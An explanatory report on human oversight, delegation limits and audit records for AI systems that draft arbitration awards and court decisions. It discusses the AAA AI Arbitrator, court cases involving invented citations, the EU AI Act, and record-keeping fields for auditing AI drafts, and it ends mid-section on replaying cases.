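# Human oversight and audit of AI systems used to resolve disputes

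## What AI dispute-resolution systems do and who checks them

Courts, arbitration bodies and online platforms have begun to use AI systems to summarise disputes, analyse evidence and draft decisions, usually on the understanding that a person will check the result before it takes effect. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop such a system while it is in use. An audit is a systematic examination of the system and its past decisions, against stated criteria, by someone who did not make those decisions. It matters who checks the system's work and how closely, because a legal decision can take away people's money or home even if they find the reasoning unconvincing.

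### Four ways to end a dispute

How much checking a system needs depends on how its output can affect the parties. In negotiation, the parties talk to each other, directly or through lawyers, and no settlement is reached unless both agree. Mediation adds a neutral person who helps them look for terms but cannot impose any. If either process succeeds, the parties sign a settlement, which binds them like any other contract.

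In arbitration and in court, a third party makes a binding decision. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker the parties have agreed to, often through a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award, though parties can also ask for a non-binding award, which serves as advice. A judge's authority comes from the state and does not require the defendant's consent.

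A party who dislikes a settlement proposal can refuse it, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the loser in court can usually appeal. The loser in an arbitration has fewer options. A court can annul the award only on narrow, mostly procedural grounds, and it does not rehear the dispute. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton explained that US federal law allows annulment only where arbitrators exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, and that courts generally cannot examine their reasoning. He doubted that even a citation invented by an AI would be enough by itself. Most mistakes that the arbitrator's own review misses will therefore never be corrected, which makes arbitration a good setting for studying that review.

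### From a file to a draft decision

In this report, a draft decision is an award, judgment or settlement proposal that an AI system writes for a person to adopt, change or reject. Most systems that produce draft decisions run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to generate more text. The software works in stages rather than simply giving the model the case papers and asking who should win.

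At intake, the parties upload contracts, invoices, emails and written arguments, and the software converts them into text that the model can process. If the software misreads a scanned page, the text will contain the error. The model then generates a summary of each document and often a timeline of the whole case. Summaries leave things out, so if an email makes six points and the summary keeps four, anyone who works from the summary misses the other two.

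Next, the system extracts the claims by identifying what each side is asking for and dividing each claim into its elements, the separate things a party has to prove. For breach of contract, these include a valid contract, a failure to perform it and a resulting loss. For each element, the software searches the file for relevant evidence and a collection of legal texts for relevant rules, then adds the passages it finds to the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, ties the output to real documents, but the model can still misread a passage and cannot use one that the search missed.

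In the last stage, the model drafts findings on each issue, an outcome (usually a sum of money) and stated reasons. Because each stage uses the output of the one before, a fault in the draft may have begun with a bad summary several steps earlier. A reviewer (the judge, arbitrator or official who must examine the draft and who answers for the final decision) cannot find that kind of fault by reading the draft alone, because the prose reads just as smoothly with the fault as without it.

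### The AI Arbitrator

The main example here is a system run by the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without a live hearing, and both parties must opt in. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, a claimant pays $2,500 to file. If the respondent declines, the association refunds the fee, and a case that already falls under one of its arbitration clauses moves to the traditional process.

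The association trained the system on more than 1,500 real construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The system uses OpenAI's models, as the reporter Feiner notes in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, and its drafts also draw on handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate the different parts of a case.

Each side first files a written submission with its position, its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on. Neither the software nor the arbitrator considers anything outside those submissions. In *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview in The Verge, the association's then president, Bridget McCormack, said a series of agents, software components that each handle part of the job, then process the case. They sort out the claims, the elements of each claim, the evidence for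 them and the legal framework. The platform then shows the parties the result so they can say whether it is right.

This is the parties' main chance to check the system. They can correct its summaries of their own claims, exhibits and law, then send the human arbitrator comments on a wider account of the case that includes its key issues and timeline. The software also selects that arbitrator from the association's national roster, but a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) mentions that the parties also review a checklist of possible conflicts of interest that the system proposes.

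The arbitrator then works through a series of screens, validating or editing each key issue. The system analyzes every issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. After that feedback, the system drafts an award with brief reasons and, where they apply, damages and costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs the award. The parties receive the signed award but do not see the draft. Under the rules, the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback.

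The American Arbitration Association's accounts of its AI Arbitrator differ on how much the software decides. Its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, presents the AI as mainly an analytical and summarising tool. But parties who accept the association's rules consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human arbitrator reviews and finalises. In the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, its chief information and innovation officer, distinguished the AI Arbitrator from ordinary summarising tools because it carries out substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes. Her description fits the workflow better than the product page's, since the arbitrator may change everything but starts from the AI's proposed answer. Whether this is compatible with the rule against delegating judgment is a separate question.

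The checks also depend on ordinary software working properly. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, developers had just fixed a defect that let arbitrators go on to award amounts before completing the required feedback on key issues, so for a while the program did not enforce a required review step. They had also fixed a defect that could let the award determination use an unfinished issue analysis. Four known faults remained open. In certain cases, for instance, the analysis of key issues might not appear, or a page could wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement. The association does not connect any of these defects with a wrong award.

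### Scope, caseload and the claimed savings

The service remains narrow. On 17 July 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* still described it as open only to construction cases and unsuitable for complex disputes, large sums or anything that needs witness testimony. The association has since added commercial cases, which, like the construction cases, are limited to two parties and decided on documents alone. The July release was limited to claims for money and excluded binding arbitration in California.

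Few people seem to have used the AI Arbitrator, at least in its first months. It had one case in February 2026, while McCormack put the association's total caseload at over half a million a year. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that it had not issued its first award as of March, partly because both sides must consent to use it.

The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, based on its own figures. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, gave nearly the same figures (20–25% faster, at least 35% cheaper) and attributed them to early testing. No award had been issued by the following March, so the figures cannot originally have come from completed cases between real opponents.

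They are also hard to reconcile with another of the association's estimates. It told Feiner that comparable cases take a human arbitrator 60 to 75 days and that it projected 30 to 45 days with the AI. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised saving. The procedural deadlines, however, allow a case to run longer than the projection. A respondent has ten business days to answer the claim, and the claimant's submission, the respondent's submission and the claimant's reply can take ten more each. With five for the award, that makes 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the feedback stage or any counterclaim. Parties who file early will finish sooner, and the 30 to 45 days may be counted from a later date. But the time a case takes depends on the parties as well as the software, and none of these figures separates the two.

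Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the harder problem of how an arbitrator can properly police a generative system's output and still save time. The association hopes to save the hours it takes to read the source documents.

The association also offers the Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The simulator applies the same analysis to one party's submissions and returns a non-binding simulated decision. A mistake in that decision may harm a negotiating strategy, but the decision cannot become an award.

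### Two other designs

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that opened in 2016, built its Solution Explorer with a much older, rule-based method. People wrote the tool's questions and branches in advance, so the same answers always lead to the same place. It gives users legal information and template letters and guides them to the right application form. It does not draft decisions, and a human tribunal member decides if the parties fail to settle. Anyone checking the tool can follow each branch and compare it with the law, which nobody can do with a language model.

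The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in China went further than the association in one respect by bringing a language model into a public court in 2024. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who studied the court's practice that year, described a process in which the judge first reaches a provisional decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them. The AI Arbitrator instead proposes the outcome, and the danger is that the human arbitrator accepts a bad one. In the process Liu and Li described, the danger is that the model's fluent argument keeps the judge from reconsidering a first impression that needed more thought.

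### Oversight, audit, auditability, interpretability and explanation

An invented case helps to separate these words, which people often use interchangeably. A roofer claims $18,000 under a contract that gives the owner 14 days after completion to report defects. The roofer finished on 1 May and the owner complained by email on 20 May, after the deadline, but the system's timeline dates the email 10 May. The draft award deducts $6,000 for defects.

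The explanation is the paragraph in the draft that justifies the deduction on the grounds that the owner complained in time. Oversight happens when the arbitrator opens the email, sees the real date and strikes out the deduction. Auditability is a property of the system and its records, which make a reliable audit possible if they preserve the email, the faulty timeline, the model version and the arbitrator's edit. Such items form the case record, from which someone can reconstruct the decision. The audit might come a year later, when an outsider takes 200 closed cases and counts how often the timelines contain wrong dates.

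Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out how the system produced its output. The wrong date may have led to the deduction, or the model might have deducted $6,000 anyway because owners usually won such deductions in the awards it learned from. The paragraph in the draft doesn't show which is true. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the stated reasons match what produced the result, and even a clear explanation can have very little of it.

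### Who needs to be able to check what

The parties know their own case best, so they are well placed to notice a missing invoice or a misread email. They also need to see whether the award answers their arguments. The reviewer needs easy access to the source documents behind every summary and finding, and enough time to open them. An institution has to look across cases, because an arbitrator who corrects one wrong date cannot know that forty colleagues corrected the same kind of error. The association says it monitors the system's performance continuously.

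A court reviewing an arbitration decision needs evidence of how it was made, especially whether the arbitrator made it. US law offers little guidance so far. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but Bloomberg Government reported that a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, parties who use the AI Arbitrator agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can request copies of stored case documents, but the association determines which are privileged or confidential. The stored record may therefore be the best evidence available, and the association controls much of the access to it even when its own process is being challenged.

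The public has the least information. Arbitration under these rules is confidential, so outsiders cannot read the cases and have to rely on aggregate figures on how many awards the system has drafted, how often arbitrators changed the result, and what an independent auditor found. The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI's judgment as with another human arbitrator's. That would be useful to know, but nobody outside the association can confirm it without access to the underlying cases.

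## Deciding what the system may do and what must stay with a person

The court or arbitral institution usually decides what work to give an AI system, within limits set by law. Most of those limits are based on the rule against delegation, which says that a person appointed to decide a dispute may accept help but may not let someone else decide it. Courts applied this rule to clerks and colleagues long before they had to apply it to software.

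### Six roles, from clerk to judge

The system's smallest role is clerical work, such as transcribing a hearing, translating a letter, sorting exhibits or drafting a timetable. Mistakes here are usually easy to spot and seldom change who wins, so spot checks and a chance for the parties to correct the transcript are generally enough. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma also count a chronology of undisputed facts as an administrative output that a tribunal can generate and adopt. But someone has to establish that the facts are undisputed. In the invented roofing case, the wrong date for the owner's email would have looked undisputed to anyone who had not opened the email.

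The next task is summarising files, which can run to thousands of pages. No arbitrator reads every page with equal care. Singh and Sharma cite a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case in which 66% of respondents supported using AI to summarise submissions, though some disagreed. Summaries leave things out, so each party should check the summary of its own arguments, and the reviewer should read the original of anything on which the result depends. Each statement in a summary should also link to its source page.

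A system that does legal research may find a case that neither side cited. Someone then has to use a recognised database to look up every authority the system cites and read the relevant passage, and the parties should be able to comment on anything new. Checking that a case exists takes a minute, but checking that it supports the point takes longer. Nobody can tell from the output alone which relevant cases the search missed.

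When the system proposes findings, it starts to apply the law to the facts. It might propose that the owner complained in time, or that interest comes to $740. In the same survey, 77% were comfortable with AI-assisted calculation of damages, costs and interest, on the reasoning that this is arithmetic. However, the calculation depends on the date from which interest runs, and that date is a finding. If the system makes its proposals issue by issue, the reviewer can reject one without discarding the rest. The reviewer needs to look at the evidence on each issue before accepting the proposed finding, and to note the reasons for accepting it.

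A full draft saves the most writing time, and human assistants have long written such drafts. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026), the South African lawyer Dario Milo recalls writing the first draft of an award for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds in 1999. Reynolds had told Milo his views on the dispute beforehand, and he revised the draft afterwards. The losing company learned of this from Reynolds's itemised bill and challenged the award. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it, holding that the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo's draft followed Reynolds's views, whereas the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator analyses the issues before the human arbitrator responds. A person reviewing such an analysis has to be ready to reach the opposite result, and needs the time and documents to do so.

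At the highest level of autonomy, the system issues a binding decision without a person reviewing it first. This could suit disputes too small for anyone to pay an arbitrator. Since nobody would catch a mistake beforehand, the institution would have to measure the error rate before launch, give either party a fresh human decision on request, and sample closed cases afterwards. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether an award is enforceable under the US Federal Arbitration Act if no human signs off on it.

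The biggest jump on this scale comes between research and proposed findings, well before the full draft. Once the system proposes findings, the reviewer is judging an existing answer instead of working one out.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court's decision in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, which Justice Martin Sheehan issued on 22 April 2026, is the fullest judicial treatment of delegation to AI so far. It also seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an award written by AI, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

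Centre de Santé Osman houses adults in care under contract with a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The home wanted payment for places it had declared available between August 2019 and July 2022, before its first resident arrived. ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, estimated the claim at 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. The contract required homes to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the association did not send its notice until August 2024. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

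Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued that the 90-day limit violated public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code does not let parties agree on their own limitation periods. Sheehan rejected this. An annulment court cannot correct an error of law, even one about a rule of public policy, and in any case Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contractual requirement to give notice within 120 days in 2012.

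Their other ground concerned the authorities cited in the award. The arbitrator had relied on an article that nobody could find and on three court decisions that did not exist; the reference numbers he gave led to unrelated cases. He had also cited an arbitration award that supposedly accepted a 30-day limit set by contract, but SOQUIJ, Quebec's public legal publisher, confirmed that no such award existed. A real decision with a similar reference number concerned a 30-day limit set by statute. These five authorities were the only ones supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning, since his other citations appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments.

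A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure, but the use of AI is not itself a ground for annulment. Sheehan therefore had to explain why the procedure required the arbitrator to decide personally. He gave four reasons. The parties choose their arbitrator, here from a list of ten, and are entitled to that person's decision. Writing out the reasons for a decision leads to better decisions, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects, in the Court of Appeal's words, "the opinion of the arbitrators alone". The public must also have confidence in arbitration. Sheehan added that arbitrators may still use researchers, clerks and translators and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the writing.

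The point about writing reasons also counts against the Shenzhen court's practice of having a model write them.

Before annulling an award for a significant breach of procedure, a court must consider the nature of the breach, whether it was liable to damage the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. Sheehan found this breach serious. The false authorities were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. He concluded that the breach had probably had a significant effect, annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

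The finding about the effect on the award is the least secure part of the judgment. The arbitrator had treated the 90-day clause as a forfeiture clause, and Sheehan noted that only legislation can create a forfeiture. Real research would therefore have undermined the arbitrator's argument, but it would also have turned up the 2012 decision, which supports the same result on different grounds. A careful arbitrator might have rewritten the reasons and still dismissed the claim. However, the court heard that an arbitrator in another dispute had decided the same question the other way. Sheehan could not settle the matter, because an annulment court may not rehear the case, but the claimants had clearly been deprived of a proper consideration of their argument.

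He also said that the outcome might differ if an arbitrator had made little use of AI or had used it on a less important issue. It might also differ in an appeal or judicial review, where the court applies a different standard and a decision without legal error might survive a procedural breach. Lawyers disagree about the lesson. Arbitration Matters' case note *Québec* emphasises that the use of AI was not itself the issue, while Sara Blake's view is clear from her title, *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026).

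### What false citations can prove

Sheehan inferred from the false authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. Sheehan needed only to find this more likely than not, and he did not think he needed an expert witness. The arbitrator's failure to check is hard to dispute, since looking up any of the three court decisions would have led him to the wrong case.

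The award would be the same whether or not the arbitrator delegated the decision itself. He could have given a chatbot the file and signed what came back. Or he could have listened to the parties, decided that 90 days meant 90 days, and then asked a chatbot for authorities to support him. In that case he delegated only research, which Sheehan allows, but failed to verify it.

A good answer to this objection is that if the parties agreed to a reasoned award and the law in it was invented, they did not get what they agreed to, whoever made the decision. That breach is in the award's reasons, so the court does not have to guess what happened in private. It would have been a safer basis for the same order.

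It would not help with a more worrying case, though. Suppose one arbitrator reads every exhibit, reaches a decision and lets a chatbot add five authorities that turn out to be false. Another opens none of the exhibits and spends ten minutes approving a system's draft, whose citations are all real because the software takes them from a legal database. The first award is at risk under the Quebec test. The second arbitrator delegated far more, but nothing in the award shows it. As software gets better at citing only real cases, courts will lose false citations as their most useful evidence of delegation, even if arbitrators are no more careful.

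An award with real citations can still contain clues that software decided the case, such as facts that were not in the file, arguments that neither side made, or silence on a party's main point. But a careless human could also leave all of these. Stronger evidence would come from records of which documents the arbitrator opened, what changed between the draft and the final version, and what the arbitrator billed for. The losing company found out about Milo from Reynolds's bill. Such evidence can also clear a decision-maker. Santé Québec relied on Canadian immigration cases in which applicants had complained about officials' use of a spreadsheet tool called Chinook. Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer, not the software, had decided.

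This evidence will be hard to get. Sheehan forbids delegation partly because deliberations are secret, but that secrecy also gives arbitrators a reason to refuse questions about whether they delegated. To enforce the rule, courts will probably need an exception to that secrecy that lets them examine how an arbitrator used the software without asking why the arbitrator preferred one side.

### Courts that did not decide the question

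Three months later, the High Court of South Africa faced similar evidence and was more cautious. *FJL v TGO* (2026), delivered on 31 July, was a divorced father's appeal against an order that kept his two children in their private school while he pursued a further appeal. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers pointed out errors in the acting judge's earlier judgment. Justice Ingrid Opperman referred to 11 discrepancies, although her table lists 12. Most were wrong references to real cases, or quotations that joined passages from different cases. One case, cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior librarian and a court researcher confirmed it.

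Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers. Her two colleagues declined to discuss AI, and all three dismissed the appeal.

The errors in Johannesburg were less extreme than those in Quebec, where every authority behind the reasoning was false. The two courts also had different powers. Opperman could decide the question again using real law, and when she did, she agreed with the acting judge's order. Sheehan could only let the award stand or annul it. An appeal court doesn't have to determine whether a machine made the decision, because it can correct the result either way.

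In a passage that does not bind later courts, Opperman added that she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that the true decision-maker was a machine. Tristan Marot and Chandni Gopal agree in MyPressportal's *The right to a human judge* (2026), noting that South Africa's constitution provides for the appointment of a "woman or man" who must take an oath. They also ask how a litigant could ever enforce the right. Opperman's survey of Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States found general acceptance of AI as an assistant for summaries, research, editing and "drafting support", if the judge verifies the output, but no country that accepted it as a decision-maker. The distinction between assistant and decision-maker leaves the hardest case open, because "drafting support" could mean polishing a paragraph or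 writing the whole judgment.

India's Supreme Court has taken a much stricter position. In a judgment of 2 July 2026 that Opperman quoted, it held that a decision based on an invented precedent is no decision at all. Courts must set it aside if even "an iota" of invented material entered the process, whether or not it affected the outcome. That rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check citations. But a party with a sound case can lose a judgment, and pay for a second hearing, because of one invented citation. Quebec's test, which depends on whether the material affected the award, seems fairer to that party.

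Courts may also decide such cases on other grounds. Broughton (2026) reports in *South Africa* that a labour commissioner relied on a nonexistent judgment when he let a claim against the Post Office proceed. The Labour Court criticised him for apparently using AI without checking its output, but held his ruling void because the Post Office was under a form of insolvency protection that barred the claim.

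The US case *LaPaglia v. Valve* could have tested the rule. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), the claimant said that a 27-page award contained facts that were false or not in evidence, including a remark about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT about the paragraph containing that remark, and it answered that the wording suggested the use of AI. The claimant argued that his contract promised "a neutral arbitrator" and that an arbitrator who relied on AI had exceeded his powers. Valve replied that ChatGPT's opinion on one paragraph was his only evidence. On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition without ruling on the use of AI, because the amount at stake did not exceed the $75,000 required for federal jurisdiction.

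ChatGPT's answer about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence. The complaint about facts from outside the record is more serious. If an arbitrator relies on facts that the parties never had a chance to answer, the procedure is defective, whether those facts came from a chatbot or from the arbitrator's memory.

### What the rules allow

Unlike the courts, the EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which bring extra duties for the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a specific set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration and mediation. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the alternative dispute resolution uses to proceedings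 whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. It also states that a person must still make the final decision.

Most uses on the scale from research to full drafts are therefore high-risk. Purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not. Summaries are harder to classify. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A supplier could claim this exemption for a summarising tool, but the claim would be fair only if the judge also read the originals. The same software could therefore be exempt in one court and high-risk in another.

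Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be subject to the duties only if they are substantially modified afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private arbitration provider could therefore launch a system in 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties until it substantially modified the system. How long that lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a substantial modification.

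Arbitration guidelines are less strict. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a London-based professional body, published a guideline in 2025 that allows arbitrators to use AI but keeps them responsible for the decision. It includes a template order that a tribunal can issue to regulate AI use in a particular case. The template is probably the guideline's most useful feature, because an order can name the permitted tasks. Singh and Sharma observe that existing guidelines define only in general terms where assistance ends and adjudication begins.

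India's Supreme Court tried to be more specific in the 57 draft regulations for courts that it published on 3 June 2026. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and only the human decision-maker is accountable. Singh and Sharma advise against copying it into arbitration. They argue that a court is a single public institution, whereas in an arbitration the lawyers, the tribunal and the arbitral institution use AI separately and owe different duties. With the AI Arbitrator, for example, the association supplies the software and the arbitrator answers for the award.

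A California bill covering lawyers, arbitrators and judicial officers became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The version that the state Senate passed in January barred arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. While the bill was before the Assembly, it would also have required arbitrators to tell the parties before using AI-generated information from outside the record and, where practical, let them comment, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a state's categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

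### Choosing a role for a particular kind of case

Within these limits, an institution still has to decide which disputes suit which role. The case for automation is easiest to make when little money is at stake. If an arbitrator would cost more than the claim is worth, the parties may get no decision without a cheap AI draft. But the institution should measure the stake against what the parties can afford to lose. A $6,000 deduction may be minor for a building company but ruinous for a roofer who works alone. Small cases also get less scrutiny afterwards, because few losing parties will pay for a court challenge. In *LaPaglia* the amount was too small for a federal court to hear the case, though state courts can hear such petitions. The institution should therefore do more of the checking itself when claims are small.

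Live witnesses are a reason to keep the system's role small. In a documents-only case, the software and the arbitrator have the same material, and the arbitrator can check each proposed finding against the documents. When the result depends on whom to believe, the arbitrator also has evidence from watching the witnesses testify. A model can usefully list contradictions between the transcript and the emails, but the arbitrator should decide who was telling the truth before reading any proposed finding on that question.

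There is also a case for leaving discretionary decisions to a person, because they are hard to check. A reviewer can show that a date is wrong, but when the law requires the best arrangement for a child, or reasonable compensation, several answers may be defensible. The reviewer then has little to test the system's proposal against and may simply accept it. Sheehan gave a different reason, writing that computer programs follow programmed logic towards a predetermined result and are too rigid for discretionary decisions. That describes British Columbia's Solution Explorer better than it describes a language model, which can produce a sensible-sounding argument for almost any outcome. For discretionary questions, the system can set out the relevant considerations and leave the answer blank.

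Consent is the most disputed criterion. Milo argues that because arbitration rests on agreement, parties who know what they are agreeing to can give AI a more substantial role, citing the AI Arbitrator as an example. The case about his own draft supports him, since the court found no breach of duty in using help that the parties had expressly or impliedly accepted. The reasoning in the Quebec judgment also supports him. Sheehan annulled the award because the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure, and if the parties had agreed to an AI draft, using one would have followed that procedure.

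The same South African court held that an assistant may "in no circumstances" take over the arbitrator's decision-making. On that view, parties can agree to more help, but the arbitrator must still decide. Sheehan's four reasons suggest a similar limit. Parties can choose a different decision-maker and can probably waive secrecy or written reasons. But they cannot waive public confidence, and the winner may need a court to enforce the award. Consent carries much less weight in court proceedings, because the defendant did not choose to be there.

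How the parties agreed also matters. Two construction companies that both opt in after a dispute has begun have made a real choice, unlike a customer who accepted an arbitration clause with an app's terms of service. The American Arbitration Association expects its tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment cases. To give informed consent, parties would also need figures on how often the system is wrong and how often arbitrators change its proposed outcome. The association's general assurance that arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as with each other provides neither figure.

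Parties who have those figures and a free choice can reasonably agree to let a system write the full draft, provided that the arbitrator still makes the decision. If they want no arbitrator, they could contract to pay whatever sum the system calculates. The winner might then have to sue on that contract like any other creditor, because a court may refuse to treat the system's output as an award.

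## Keeping a record from which a decision can be checked

Parties may accept an AI draft on condition that the arbitrator still decides, but a signed award doesn't show whether the arbitrator did so or whether the software lost an exhibit. Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that the parties, the appeal courts and the public must be able to scrutinise every step of a court's decision. For an AI draft, that requires a case record of what the software and the reviewer each did.

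An institution can keep a good record without anyone understanding the model, by storing what went into it, what came out, and what people did with the output. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, argue that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable.

### The fields of the record

| What the record holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every file received, with its time of arrival and the text extracted from it | Did the system have the document in readable form? |
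| The passages passed to the model on each issue | Which evidence and law could the model use? |
| The model version and prompt version | Which system produced this draft? |
| The settings | How much did chance affect the output? |
| Intermediate outputs, such as summaries and timelines | At which stage did a mistake begin? |
| The exhibit and the legal rule behind each finding | What supports the finding? |
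| The result of looking up each authority in a legal database | Does the cited law exist, and does it support the point? |
| Every human edit, with its time and reason | What did the reviewer do? |

Institutions already have to keep the parties' files. Keeping the text extracted from those files is just as important, because the model works from that text. A badly scanned letter looks normal in an exhibit list even if the software extracted no text from it. The record should also contain a hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

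The passages given to the model are easy to leave out of the record, because the software assembles them for one request and may then discard them. For each issue, the record should contain the search terms, the passages found, and any passages the software dropped to save space.

The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the institution gives the model. Adding a sentence that tells the model to insist on strict proof of approval can change the results in hundreds of cases, even though the model is the same. The record should therefore also show who approved the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that combines technical events with human approvals and waivers. Each entry gives the time, the type of event, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model and the place where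 it was running. An institution could require an approval entry before any new version goes live. The three researchers built a small working version of the log, but they leave to later studies whether such logs change how people behave.

Intermediate outputs let an auditor trace a mistake to its source, and their timestamps help identify the cases it affected. When the American Arbitration Association fixed the defect that let arbitrators skip required feedback, a timestamped log of each step would have been enough to list the cases involved.

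A finding that something did not happen, such as "the owner never approved this work", cannot link to an exhibit the way a finding that something happened can. Its only support is a search that found nothing, so the record has to show what the software searched and how. The record should also state which side had the burden of proof. Linna and Linna warn that a system bypasses a basic part of procedural justice if it decides on weak evidence without correctly applying that burden.

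### A missing approval

In an invented case, a subcontractor claims that a building owner owes a $40,000 balance and $9,000 for digging an extra trench. The owner replies that the work finished 12 days late and claims the agreed $500 a day, or $6,000. Under the contract, extra work needs the owner's written approval, which may be an email. The draft decision allows the balance and the delay claim but refuses the $9,000 on the grounds that the owner did not approve the trench in writing. It awards the subcontractor $40,000 − $6,000 = $34,000, and the arbitrator signs it.

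Some months later, an auditor picks the case to examine. The finding on the extra work links to the approval clause in the contract but to no exhibit, so the auditor checks the search behind it. The software searched the extracted text of all 31 files and found no approval. But the list of files shows that the software extracted no text from exhibit 14, a photograph of a phone screen that the subcontractor had uploaded. The auditor opens the photograph and finds an email in which the owner tells the subcontractor to go ahead with the trench for $9,000.

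The email was in the file from the start but never reached the model. With the approval counted, the sum is $40,000 + $9,000 − $6,000 = $43,000. The record also shows that the arbitrator accepted the finding without editing it and never opened exhibit 14 on the platform, so the human check failed as well.

Without the record, an auditor who read the whole file would still find the email but could only guess why it played no part in the award. The model might have misread it, which would call for a better model, or the arbitrator might have thought it a forgery and failed to say so, which would call for fuller reasons. The record shows that the conversion software extracted no text from the email, so the software needs improving. The same software handles every case, so the institution can now search its records for other exhibits that yielded no text.

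This may not help the subcontractor, who may no longer be able to recover the $9,000. An automatic warning when a file yields no text would have helped more than the audit, and would have needed only one field of the record.

### Checking that authorities exist

For each authority in a draft, software can extract the reference, search a recognised database, and store the database's name, the time and the result so that an outsider can repeat the search. The software should compare the parties' names, the court and the date as well as the reference number, because several of the arbitrator's numbers in the ARIHQ case belonged to real but unrelated decisions. If the draft quotes a judgment, the software should also search the full text for the quoted words. That would catch quotations joined together from different judgments, like those in the South African appeal.

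An authority may exist even if a search fails to find it, because no database is complete. Many arbitration awards are confidential, and some court decisions are never published. The record should read "not found in this database", and a person should then obtain a copy or strike out the authority. Even if it exists, an authority that nobody can obtain should not support a finding, because the losing party cannot check it.

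A person should judge whether a real decision supports the point, and the record should include that person's name and the paragraph relied on. A second language model could suggest an answer, but someone would have to check that too. Linna and Linna describe two mistakes that would be missed by checking only that a source exists. The passage may be a side remark rather than part of the reasoning that decided the earlier case, or the draft may apply today's version of a statute to events that happened under an older one. The record should therefore include the text of the rule as it stood on the relevant date.

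### Running a case again

An auditor who doubts a draft may want to replay it by giving the same system the same input and comparing the outputs. Replay can also test a repair: in the invented case, the auditor could add the text of the email and see whether the model now allows the $9,000. Replay is difficult because the same input can produce different outputs.

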